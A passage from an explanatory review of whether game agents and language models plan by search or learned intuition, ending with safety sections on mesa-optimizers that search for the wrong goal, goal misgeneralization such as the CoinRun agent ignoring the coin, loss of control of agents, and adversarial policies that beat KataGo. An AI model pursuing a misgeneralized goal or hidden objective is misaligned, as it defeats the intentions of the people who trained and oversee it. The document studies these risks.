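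In Sokoban, much of the skill carries over. Guez and colleagues trained their agents on levels with four boxes and tested them on levels with seven. The success rate of the three-layer network fell by 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for a one-layer version and 34% for an earlier agent with a built-in planning method. The three-layer network also needed less variety in training. After training on only 10,000 levels, it did 6.5% worse on new levels than on those it had seen, while the one-layer version did 33.5% worse. One would expect these results from an agent that had learned a method instead of a collection of solutions, but the three-layer network also had more weights and did about three times as much computation.

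Puzzles designed by people were harder. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted their network to boards of any size and tested it on a public collection of these puzzles. Its method was general enough to solve some levels larger than its training boards, but it was far from reliable. It solved 221 of 486 levels no larger than its training boards, 38 of 203 that were larger in one dimension, and 64 of 484 that were larger in both. The larger levels are often harder in other ways too, so size alone may not explain the decline. In one small level outside the collection, the network endlessly tried to push two boxes onto the same target.

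p.b. proposed retraining the chess network Leela on helpmates, in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate. In the solution, Black's king may walk into a corner while another black piece blocks its escape. The pieces move as usual, but Black makes replies that no sensible opponent would play. A learned look-ahead algorithm could still search through the legal moves for the new goal, while a large store of patterns for beating an opponent would become useless.

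However, as Jenner's reply implied, quick learning would not show that Leela looks ahead. Leela has already learned how the pieces move, which squares they control and what a trapped king looks like, all of which is useful in a helpmate.

Slow learning would not rule out look-ahead either. Leela's look-ahead may work only for the replies of a hostile opponent, in which case retraining would have to change the mechanism itself. The network would also have to unlearn its judgments of who is winning, because a black move that loses at once may now be the solution. p.b. accepted that the result would probably be hard to interpret.

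Two comparisons could make the test more informative. Researchers could retrain a second copy of Leela with the attention links that carry future moves disabled, and see whether it learned helpmates more slowly than the original. They could also check whether the original, after retraining, used the same heads as before to connect a cooperative reply to the present move. If the original learned faster and reused those heads, simply knowing how the pieces move would be a less likely explanation for its success.

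Cruz made a small test of this kind with ordinary rules. L12H12 responds strongly when a sacrifice leads to mate, so Cruz looked for puzzles in which two different sacrifices both force mate on the second move. Lichess's four million puzzles seemed to contain none, so Cruz composed several by hand. Leela sometimes chose neither mate, even though the positions were fairly simple. In one position, L12H12 still linked the right squares, but weakly. When Cruz changed that position to make some rook moves less attractive, Leela preferred the mates and the links became much stronger.

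The mechanism worked in at least one unfamiliar case, but it did not reliably determine the move. A mixture of look-ahead and learned preferences explains this better than either would alone, though a few handmade positions can't establish how common such a mixture is. Leela solved about half of the much larger set of composed problems that p.b. collected, which is also consistent with a mixture. Cruz suggests trying versions of chess with slightly different rules. These could tell search from recognition better than helpmates do if the new rule changed how a line ends but left its first moves looking familiar.

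### Does the internal plan decide the action?

If a network chooses its action by searching, changing its internal plan should change the action in a predictable way. If it relies on recognition, the effect depends on how it uses the future moves it represents. If those moves are only a by-product of recognizing a pattern, changing them should not affect the action. If the network has stored the whole sequence as an amortized plan, changing them could redirect the action just as it would in a network that searches.

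In Sokoban, researchers have replaced an agent's plan with another and watched the agent follow the new one. This is stronger evidence than making a good move less likely. In a later study, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the network's channels directly, without a probe, and measured how often they could make the agent take a different action from the one it had chosen.

| What the edited channels hold | Success rate |
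|---|---|
| Future pushes of the boxes | 86.3% |
| Future steps of the agent | 53.2% |
| The agent's next action only | 98.9–99.7% |

The last row has the highest scores but is the weakest evidence about planning, because its channels hold a decision the network has already made. Changing them is almost the same as changing the network's output. The first row is better evidence because its channels hold pushes that may be many steps ahead. The channels for the agent's own steps score lower partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the researchers also included cases where it was.

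No result as direct exists for Leela. Jenner and colleagues made the network less likely to choose good moves but did not steer it to new ones. The closest result comes from Lin and colleagues, who got Leela to drop the mate on h7 by making a rook appear to defend against it. Their edit changed how the network represented the current board, not a move it had planned.

Leela can also compute a line and then play a different move, as the puzzles with overridden solutions show. Sandmann and colleagues found that in 63.4% of these puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last attention step. Only the final feed-forward step remained, and it processes each square separately, so it can't bring in information from elsewhere on the board. The late turn toward safe moves is therefore unlikely to come from discovering a better line.

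To show that search controls the choice, researchers would have to change how a network evaluates a line of moves without changing the moves themselves. Taufeeque and colleagues came close in Sokoban. They reversed the negative values at walls, and the network kept bad routes. A chess version would make the end of one line look better or worse to the network and check whether its choice of first move changed accordingly.

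| Test | What search predicts | What recognition predicts | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing lines | The choice follows what each line gains at its end | The choice follows how well each move fits a familiar pattern | In Leela, disturbing one line's follow-up often helps the rival move, but stored patterns could explain this. In Sokoban, rival routes for a box suppress each other |
| Extra computation | Choices improve, especially on hard problems | No gain once the network has taken in the position | The Sokoban agent gains about 5% on medium levels. Leela's fixed depth rules out a direct test |
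| Unfamiliar problems | Skill carries over if the rules stay the same and the network can judge where lines end | Skill drops when familiar patterns are missing | The Sokoban agent copes well with extra boxes and less well with large boards. Leela solves about half of the composed problems. The helpmate test remains a proposal |
| Changing the plan | The action changes to match the new plan or its new value | No effect if the plan is a by-product, but a change if the network stored the whole sequence | New plans usually redirect the Sokoban agent. In Leela, disturbing future squares weakens good moves, and late layers override some solutions |

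## Planning in language models, hidden and written out

Like Leela, a language model runs through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. It can also carry intermediate results forward, as the Sokoban agent does, because each new pass can draw on the activations of earlier tokens and on the text the model has already written. It can therefore do both latent planning, which takes place in the activations and doesn't appear in the text, and written planning, which takes place in the chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models produce before their answer.

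### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known evidence of latent planning comes from poetry. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. A model that improvised would write most of the second line before selecting a word that rhymed and made sense.

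The researchers then changed the plan. When they suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead and wrote different words leading up to it. When they injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the new line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. One poem about moonlight, which would have ended in "night", moved to a green meadow instead. In the carrot couplet, the intervention worked only at the line break. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some plans, or the model may sometimes write a line without planning its ending.

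The two candidate words suggest that the model can represent more than one possible ending, but they don't show that it compared the resulting lines, as a search would.

### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned the couplet result into a general definition. Suppose a model has read $n$ tokens and holds a representation of a later word or concept $t$. The model is planning if that representation meets two conditions:

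- **Forward planning:** it causes the model to produce $t$ at position $n+k$, where $k>1$.
- **Backward planning:** it causes the model to write words before $t$ that prepare for it.

The second condition excludes simple anticipation. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" whichever city came next, so the early representation doesn't affect the words before the city's name.

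English articles provide a simple test of both conditions. A model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an accountant", but it can choose "an" over "a" only if it has already represented the noun. Hanna and Ameisen gave such sentences to five models from the open Qwen-3 family, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. All five usually wrote "a" where it was correct. The two smallest always wrote "a", the next two did better, and only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the sentences that required it.

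To find the cause, the researchers used transcoders, which resemble the sparse replacements that Lin and colleagues built for Leela's layers. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and they activated other features that promote "an". Setting these planning features to zero made the models less likely to write "an", and multiplying them by five often corrected models that had failed. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, probably because "a" is the default and needs no plan.

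The noun's features promote "an" partly through intermediate features, not only through a direct link between words that often occur together. When Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, so that only direct effects remained, the interventions became much weaker. The same kind of planning features appeared in a second task, in which the model had to subtract and then write "there is 1" or "there are 2". The model may treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but it is harder to believe that it does so with these phrases.

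In the subtraction task, the smaller models could often work out the number but still wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had planning features too, but far fewer were active when they failed than when they succeeded. In these tasks, planning seems to develop gradually as models get larger.

Planning a whole line of verse was much harder. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 opening lines, and the largest model completed about 60% with a full rhyme. It usually planned little in advance. Near the end of the second line, features that detect the approaching line end made the model attend to the end of the first line, retrieve the sound to match and choose a word.

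The researchers tested for longer plans by suppressing the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosting those for a different rhyme. The 14-billion-parameter model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the first condition. To test the second condition, they removed the last word from each altered line and its original, then steered the model toward the new rhyme again. The model found a suitable word about equally often after either, so the altered lines did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the originals.

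Even the forward result is weak evidence of planning. A feature for the sound "-ayed" at the end of the first line records how that line ended. Changing this feature would also change the rhyme in a model that doesn't plan ahead and only uses the feature when it reaches the rhyming word.

Hanna and Ameisen did find hints of short-range preparation. In a few couplets, the model had features for a specific coming word, such as "night", before it wrote the phrase "in the night". Boosting such features in ordinary stories sometimes led models to produce the whole phrase, and larger models did so more often. The effect depended on the strength of the boost.

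Ordinary training may do little to encourage planning. The model predicts each token of a text someone else wrote. If it wrongly predicts "a", the text supplies "an" anyway, and the mistake doesn't affect what follows. In reinforcement learning on its own output, the model has to continue from the tokens it chose earlier, which may encourage planning. Developers now train most reasoning models partly in this way, so results from small models may understate how much the largest ones plan.

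### Where a model stores its rhyme

Two studies examined more models and asked where they store information about a rhyme. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found that they could change a rhyme, or the answer to a question, by steering the activations of many models. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared two places, the last word of the first line and the line break after it. A model that still relies on the last word may just be looking back at it, whereas one that has moved the information to the line break has at least prepared the rhyme before starting the new line.

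Ma and Rui first trained probes on 14 models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. At the line break, the probes predicted the rhyming word, about eight tokens ahead, far better than they predicted a token that far ahead in ordinary text. In the largest models of all three families, they also predicted the rhyming word clearly better at the line break than at the next token. This evidence alone would suggest that many large models plan their rhymes at the line break.

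Activation patching gave a different result. In one pair of prompts, the first line ended in "fright" in one version and "fear" in the other. The researchers patched activations from the "fear" version into the "fright" version at one location and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear". In one successful case, the model wrote that someone would "appear". The table shows the share of completions that used the new rhyme when the researchers replaced the activations at every layer.

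| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

Only the largest Gemma model relied on the line break. In the other 13 models, patching the activations there had almost no effect, although a probe could often read the rhyme from them. The bracket-matching transformers also contained information that a probe could read but the model did not use.

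In Gemma-3-27B, control of the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break at around layer 30 of 62. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. Passing the new rhyme through only those heads achieved about 90% of the effect of replacing all activations at the line break in the best single layer. Five randomly chosen heads had no effect.

These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions each. Ma and Rui measured only whether the rhyme changed, so even the Gemma result meets just the first of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. It doesn't show that Gemma wrote toward its rhyme, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model doesn't make the transfer, so size alone doesn't explain which models do.

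### Hidden steps in newer models

More recent Claude models can carry out several steps of reasoning without writing them down. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked key results on other models, including Claude Opus 4.5. They looked for activations that make a model more likely to say a given word, either now or later. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated

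$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the activation at the final layer for the same token or a later one. The average covers many tokens in a thousand texts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and passing the result to the output stage gives a list of words that the activation tends to make the model say. This improves on the logit lens, which works poorly in early layers.

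In one test, the researchers told Claude to evaluate $3^2 - 2$ in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the sentence, the list showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although Claude wrote only the sentence. When the researchers suppressed this whole class of representations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

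The hidden arithmetic experiment shows that a recent model can chain steps within its activations, which it would need to do to compare possible futures there. This isn't planning, because "nine" is an intermediate result and not a future action. To search, the model would also have to represent the paths it rejects.

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for such paths in small symbolic worlds described in text, where a model had to choose a route. Sion used a probe to try to read the continuation of a route the model had not chosen. The probe got both members of a matched pair right only 2% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a baseline given only the text and the model's choice. Exploratory work then showed that identifying the chosen route could be enough to work out the target by elimination, so even a successful probe would have proved little. In a version without this shortcut,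 accuracy was 52.1%, indistinguishable from guessing between two options.

Sion stresses that these failures don't show that the model lacked the information, and cites Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, who did find information about unused correct continuations in several tasks. But the model could have that information from its general knowledge of the task, without comparing alternatives when it chooses.

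### How far ahead a chain of thought is planned

A model that writes out its reasoning might already have the whole argument in its activations when it begins. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* on 12 kinds of task, using Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they had trained on those tasks. At each token of the chain of thought, they used probes to predict the next few tokens, the total length of the reasoning and the final answer.

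One of the tasks, parity, was to determine whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The models went through the sequence digit by digit. The table shows the average probability that the probe gave the correct answer after each of the last few digits. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Point in the reasoning | Smaller, specially trained model | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
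| Two digits still to count | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| One digit still to count | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| All digits counted | 0.97 | 0.94 |

With one digit left, the model had already written nearly the whole count, and the last digit was in the prompt. A single step of look-ahead would have given the answer, but the probe found no sign of that step. In another task, deciding whether two points on a graph were connected, the answer also became readable only after the model had written out a complete path or cycle.

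On general-knowledge questions, by contrast, a probe could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of the reasoning. Its accuracy was above chance but below the model's own accuracy without any chain of thought. Xu and colleagues interpret this early signal as a rough impression based on pattern matching. Skipping the written reasoning when the signal was strong let Qwen3-32B answer 16% of common-sense questions directly, but none of the Parity problems, with almost no loss of accuracy across all tasks.

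The models also couldn't reliably predict how long their reasoning would be. The apparent exceptions were tasks such as Parity, where the length of the reasoning follows the length of the input. Predictions were poor on the graph task, which has no such shortcut.

Tests that use parity may understate how far ahead language models plan. Transformers are known to find parity hard to solve in a single pass, so writing out the count is a sensible way for a model to reach the answer. A model could also plan which method to use without knowing the answer, and Xu and colleagues' probes would detect such a plan only indirectly, through the upcoming words or the length of the text. Still, their results suggest that on problems with many dependent steps, these two models compute the answer as they write rather than report one they already have.

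### Search trees in written reasoning

If a model plans in the text it writes, that text should reveal how it plans. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tested this with the four-in-a-row game that van Opheusden and colleagues had used to study people. They chose it partly because models are less likely to have memorized it than chess or Go. In a tournament of 1,404 games, each of 27 language models played every other model four times. Thirteen of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, provided only summaries of their reasoning. The other 14 provided full chains of thought, 9,696 in total.

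GPT-5 turned each chain of thought into a search tree. If a model wrote that it could play at one square and that the opponent might then block at either of two others, the tree had one candidate move with two replies. To check the results, a person converted 140 of the chains into trees by hand. GPT-5 reproduced three-quarters of these trees exactly, and most of the rest contained only small errors. It missed slightly more moves deeper in the trees, but it also added about as many by mistake, so the measured depth was not systematically too low.

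The researchers measured each model's search depth by averaging the length of the longest line in each of its trees. These averages ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies across the 14 models, with a mean of 1.78. Van Opheusden and colleagues had estimated 4 to 6 plies for people, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the human depth was inferred from moves, while the models' depth counts only what they wrote.

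Models that wrote larger trees won more games. GPT-OSS-120B played at two levels of reasoning effort, and it wrote larger trees and won more often at the higher one. But the benefit seemed to come from breadth. Once Chen and colleagues accounted for the number of first moves a model considered, the depth of its lines no longer predicted its win rate.

### Whether deeper lines affect the move

A model can write a long line of play and then ignore it. To find out whether these models did, Chen and colleagues compared several rules for turning a written tree into a choice. All the rules used the same estimate $h(s)$ of how good a position looks, based on patterns of pieces. One rule gives the position after a candidate move the value

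$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \min_{s'} V(s')$$

where the positions $s'$ follow from the replies that the model wrote down. The minimum stands for the opponent's best reply, and a maximum takes its place on the model's own later moves. A position with no written continuation simply has the value $h(s)$. With $\gamma = 1$, the rule uses the full tree. With $\gamma = 0$, it is myopic and ignores everything after the candidate move.

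Suppose that move A creates a strong threat and looks worth 3, but the written reply leaves a position worth −2. Move B looks worth 2, and the written reply leaves 1. A scores higher under the myopic rule, and B scores higher under the full-tree rule. For intermediate values of $\gamma$, A is worth $3 - 5\gamma$ and B is worth $2 - \gamma$, so B overtakes A at $\gamma = 0.25$. Chen and colleagues turned values like these into probabilities with a softmax, which here gives A a probability of 73% under the myopic rule and 5% under the full-tree rule.

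The myopic rule predicted the moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. Where the two rules disagreed and one was right, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The best-fitting $\gamma$ was close to zero for every model. The written trees still mattered, because the myopic rule also did better than a rule that considered every legal move. The models seem to have used their reasoning mainly to choose a short list of moves, then judged each one by the board immediately after it. Models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more often.

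The result depends somewhat on how the researchers measured the value of a position. When they replaced the patterns from human research with a more general set, the myopic rule still fitted better than the full-tree rule for every model. But $\gamma$ rose to between 0.21 and 0.44 in three of the 13 fits (GPT-OSS-120B at both effort levels and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking), so the deeper positions may have had some influence on these models' choices.

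The full-tree rule may also be at a disadvantage because it scores moves at different points in the game. It scores a move with no written replies on the position right after the model plays it, but a move with written replies on the position after the opponent has answered. The opponent's extra piece usually makes the position look worse for the model. If models write the most replies to the moves they favor, the rule will lower the scores of the moves they go on to choose.

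The researchers therefore also edited the chain of thought itself. For three models, they removed paragraphs, gave the shortened version back to the model and asked for a move. In every condition, they removed the paragraphs that stated the final decision, so the model couldn't copy it.

| Other paragraphs removed | How often the move changed, in the three models |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% to 2.1% |
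| All paragraphs on the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The same, but with paragraphs that mention only first moves put back | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| The same, but with paragraphs on the opponent's replies also put back | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |
| All paragraphs on the most discussed rejected move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |

Removing the discussion of the chosen move often changed the model's choice, so the text clearly had an influence. But the shallow paragraphs alone restored most of the original choices, and adding the opponent's replies made almost no difference. Written look-ahead therefore need not determine a model's move, even when it looks like a search.

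This experiment shows that the model didn't need the deeper lines when it made its final choice, but those lines may still have shaped the judgments it wrote along the way. A shallow paragraph may contain a judgment, such as that a move is strong, that the model reached by working through the replies. The model can still follow that judgment after the replies are removed. A stronger test would change a deep line while the model was still reasoning, for example by inserting a reply that refutes the move it favors, and then let it continue.

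Chen and colleagues offer several explanations for the short-sightedness. A transformer may have difficulty carrying values back through a tree scattered over a long text. Ignoring deep lines may also be sensible if the model's record of the board often becomes wrong as it considers more moves. In that case, models that track the board more accurately should start to rely on deeper lines.

### Results from newer models

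All of the models in the tournament date from 2025 or earlier, and the study covers one small game, so its numbers don't describe today's strongest models. In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied some newer models on life-and-death problems in Go, where a player must find the move that saves or captures a group of stones. They also turned written reasoning into search trees. Their models included Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi-K2.5, a successor to one of the models that Chen and colleagues tested.

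The deepest lines Kimi-K2.5 wrote averaged about 5 steps. The trees end each line with a judgment such as "win" or "lose", which seems to count as a step, so these lines probably contained about four moves. That is more than any model averaged in four-in-a-row, although Go problems may require longer lines. The average depth stayed between 4.6 and 5.3 as the problems got harder, while accuracy fell sharply. When Kimi-K2.5 had to find the first move without a list of options, it solved 28% of the easy problems and 4% of the hard ones.

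Bai and colleagues also scored how well each model directed its effort, based on how early it found the right first move and how little of its reasoning it spent on wrong ones. Stronger models scored higher mainly because they proposed the correct move sooner and stayed with it. This suggests that recognition guides much of their written search, as a policy network guides AlphaZero's. Still, most of the models organized their search more like an unguided program than like KataGo, a Go engine that combines a neural network with tree search.

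Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 80% of the easy problems when given four moves to choose from, but only 19% of the hard ones without those choices. Like other closed models, it shows only a summary of its reasoning, so researchers can't tell how deep its full search went. The Go study also measures only how models organize the lines they write, not whether the deeper lines determine the move. Repeating Chen and colleagues' edits on newer models whose full chains of thought are visible would show whether those models still choose as if they had looked only one move ahead.

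## What each case implies for predicting an agent

In familiar situations, an observer can predict an agent from its past behavior, whether it searches or acts on learned intuition. In situations its training didn't cover, the two kinds of agent should fail differently, and researchers disagree about which is more dangerous. Some fear an agent that searches competently for ways to reach the wrong goal, while others fear one whose learned responses stop working without any visible sign.

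### A search for the wrong thing

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) set out the standard version of the worry about search. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. The definition depends on what happens inside the system, not on what the system achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching for a shape that works.

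Training searches through possible settings of a network's weights. If the resulting network also searches, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer. Programmers choose the objective that training rewards, but not the network's own objective, which only has to produce good results in training. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things will behave identically. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the agent that looks for red things will navigate skillfully to the furniture.

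Hubinger and colleagues expect training to produce search mainly in varied environments. In their simplified model, training has a total optimization effort $P$ to spend on $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. The network can do an amount $x$ of optimization itself whenever it acts, but building a network with that ability costs $f(x)$. Training then favors

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[ \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x \right]$$

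The fraction is the training effort left for stored answers to each kind of situation, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. The network's own search, $x$, applies in full to every kind. Suppose $P$ is 10,000 and $f(x)$ is $x^2$. With 10 kinds of situation, the best $x$ is 5 out of a total of about 1,000 for each kind, so stored answers supply nearly all of the total. With 100 kinds, the best $x$ is 50 out of 125. With 1,000 kinds, all of the training effort goes into building the search.

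Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model rests on questionable simplifications. If it is even roughly right, agents trained for the widest range of tasks are the most likely to search, and people will also use these agents most often in new situations. Hubinger and colleagues also expect search to be more likely in agents whose memory lasts from step to step. That fits the evidence for planning, which is stronger in the Sokoban agent than in Leela.

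### Why learned intuition might be safer

In *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, Millidge argues that amortized agents are probably much safer than direct optimizers. With enough computing power, a direct optimizer can depart arbitrarily far from anything it has done before. An amortized agent can only extend its learned mapping, which neural networks do poorly far from their training data, so it should keep behaving much as it has before.

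Extra computing power only makes an amortized agent match its training data more closely, so if dangerous actions are very unlikely given those data, a better network will also be safer. Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves the AI alignment problem. The training data contain only people's guesses about the solution, so a better model will imitate those guesses more closely.

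The argument relies on the assumptions that the training data are safe, that networks generalize predictably and that no search develops inside them. Commenters challenged all three. An agent that produces its own training data and explores widely will find many of the unwanted solutions that a planner would find. One commenter suspected that removing these solutions from the data would be as hard as keeping a planner away from them. Another objected that almost any behavior can be described as modeling a distribution, so fitting that description doesn't make an agent harmless.

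Millidge hopes for predictability because scaling laws relate a network's error to its size, data and computing power. A commenter replied that the known laws concern data similar to the training data. Errors in unfamiliar situations may also shrink as networks grow, but nobody can list all those situations, so it is hard to predict by how much.

Millidge concedes in a postscript that people would overestimate a network's safety if training did produce a direct optimizer inside it. One commenter considered this possibility the main danger and found it strange that Millidge left it for a postscript. Developers can also build a planner around an amortized model. A comment mentions AutoGPT, an early program that ran a language model in a loop to pursue a goal.

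Another commenter suggested a way to compare the two kinds of optimization fairly. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers. Developers can train the language model until it produces high-scoring answers on the first try, which is amortization, or have it write many answers and keep the highest-scoring one, which is direct optimization. Both methods can exploit flaws in the reward model, and in experiments cited in the comment, the damage followed a different curve for each. Those experiments used familiar kinds of input, so they don't show which method behaves better on unfamiliar ones.

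### The agent that ran past the coin

Even if an amortized agent stays close to its past behavior, that behavior may be wrong in a new situation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one that training rewarded.

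This resembles the red-door example, but nobody has shown that the CoinRun agent searches. Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralization doesn't require a mesa-optimizer, and running to the right could simply be a learned habit. Using Millidge's argument, we would have correctly predicted that the agent would keep doing what it had always done. But it had always run both to the right and to the coin, and the argument gives us no way to tell which it would keep doing.

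The network's estimates of future reward would not have been enough to predict the agent's behavior either. They were highest when the agent stood next to the wall at the end of a level, and adding a coin did not clearly change them. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

Later work reproduced the result and found that it is easy to prevent if developers know what to vary. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59% of the changed levels, barely more than the 55.5% for a simple baseline agent. Langosco and colleagues had found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In real tasks, however, developers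 may not know which coincidences in the training data they need to remove.

The coin agent is an old example of a problem that is still current. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the coin agent to explain how AI systems can acquire unintended goals, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) includes goal misgeneralization among the ways people could lose control of AI agents.

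Researchers have recently tried to predict the goals an agent will pursue from its training history. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to find objects of a certain shape and color in mazes, then trained many of them on a second goal object. They then offered the agents pairs of objects and recorded which one each agent reached first. The choices were fairly consistent. Among the 108 agents in the main analysis, a single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second.

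Brown and Young also built a model that predicts these preferences from the training goals alone. For an agent trained on one object, and with no preferences to begin with, the predicted value of a new object as a share of the trained object's value is

$$\frac{\phi' \cdot S S^\top \phi}{\lVert S^\top \phi \rVert^2}$$

Here $\phi$ lists the features of the trained object, $\phi'$ lists the features of the new object, and $S$ describes how readily the network learns to value each feature. Suppose shape has a weight of 2 in $S$, color has a weight of 1, and the features don't interact. An agent trained on red crosses will then value a blue cross four-fifths as much as a red cross, and a red ring one-fifth as much.

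The weights in $S$ are hard to guess in advance. Brown and Young's agents usually followed shape more than color. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. An observer therefore needs to know both the training examples and which features the network picks up from them. Brown and Young fitted $S$ to the behavior of similar agents, using one type of network and one kind of maze, so their method is still far from predicting what a large language model will pursue.

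### Superhuman Go programs beaten by weak players

Search can fail to catch the errors of learned intuition. The Go program KataGo combines the two, as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary specifically to beat KataGo. The adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. The adversary was otherwise a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs.

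KataGo's estimated win probability was typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. More search reduced the number of defeats but did not come close to ending them.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. Even so, 4,096 simulations make KataGo much stronger than the best humans, and 10 million take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The search probably helps little because it relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network wrongly rates the ring as safe, a longer search will keep choosing moves that lead to it, unless it reaches the capture.

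KataGo's developer added examples of such rings to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense and two others. One alternately trained an adversary and the Go program against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer. The two programs that had trained against known attacks learned to beat them, but newly trained adversaries defeated all three programs. When the programs used 65,536 simulations per move, these adversaries won 56% of games against KataGo's improved network, 42% against the program trained over nine rounds and 78% against the transformer.

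More search stopped some of the new attacks. One adversary won 81% of its games when the defended program used 512 simulations, but only 4% when it used 4,096. The rings in the attacks differed in size and shape in ways that hardly matter to a human player, but the defended programs failed to apply what they had learned about one kind of ring to another, as one would expect if they had stored particular patterns without learning the general concept.

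The Go programs in these tests date from 2024 or earlier. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites the attacks on KataGo as an example of the flaws that remain in programs trained like AlphaZero. The defeats show that an excellent average record can hide a weakness that a determined opponent will find. Because the adversaries trained specifically to cause these errors, their wins don't measure how often such errors happen in ordinary play.

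### A blocked corridor

An invented case shows what an observer would need to know about each kind of agent. A robot carries parcels from a loading door to an office. The route along a corridor takes 10 steps, one through a laboratory takes 12, and one through a hall takes 16. The corridor was open throughout training, and the robot always used it. Then a barrier closes the corridor.

If the robot searches, it will compare the two remaining routes. Let $d$ be the penalty, measured in steps, that its objective attaches to disturbing the laboratory. The robot will go through the laboratory if

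$$12 + d < 16$$

which means that $d$ is less than 4. Its past behavior gives no clue to $d$, because the corridor was the best route whatever the penalty was. An observer who knows the objective can predict the choice, provided the observer also knows the robot's world model, its internal picture of how the building works. If that model wrongly shows the laboratory door as locked, the robot will use the hall even when $d$ is zero.

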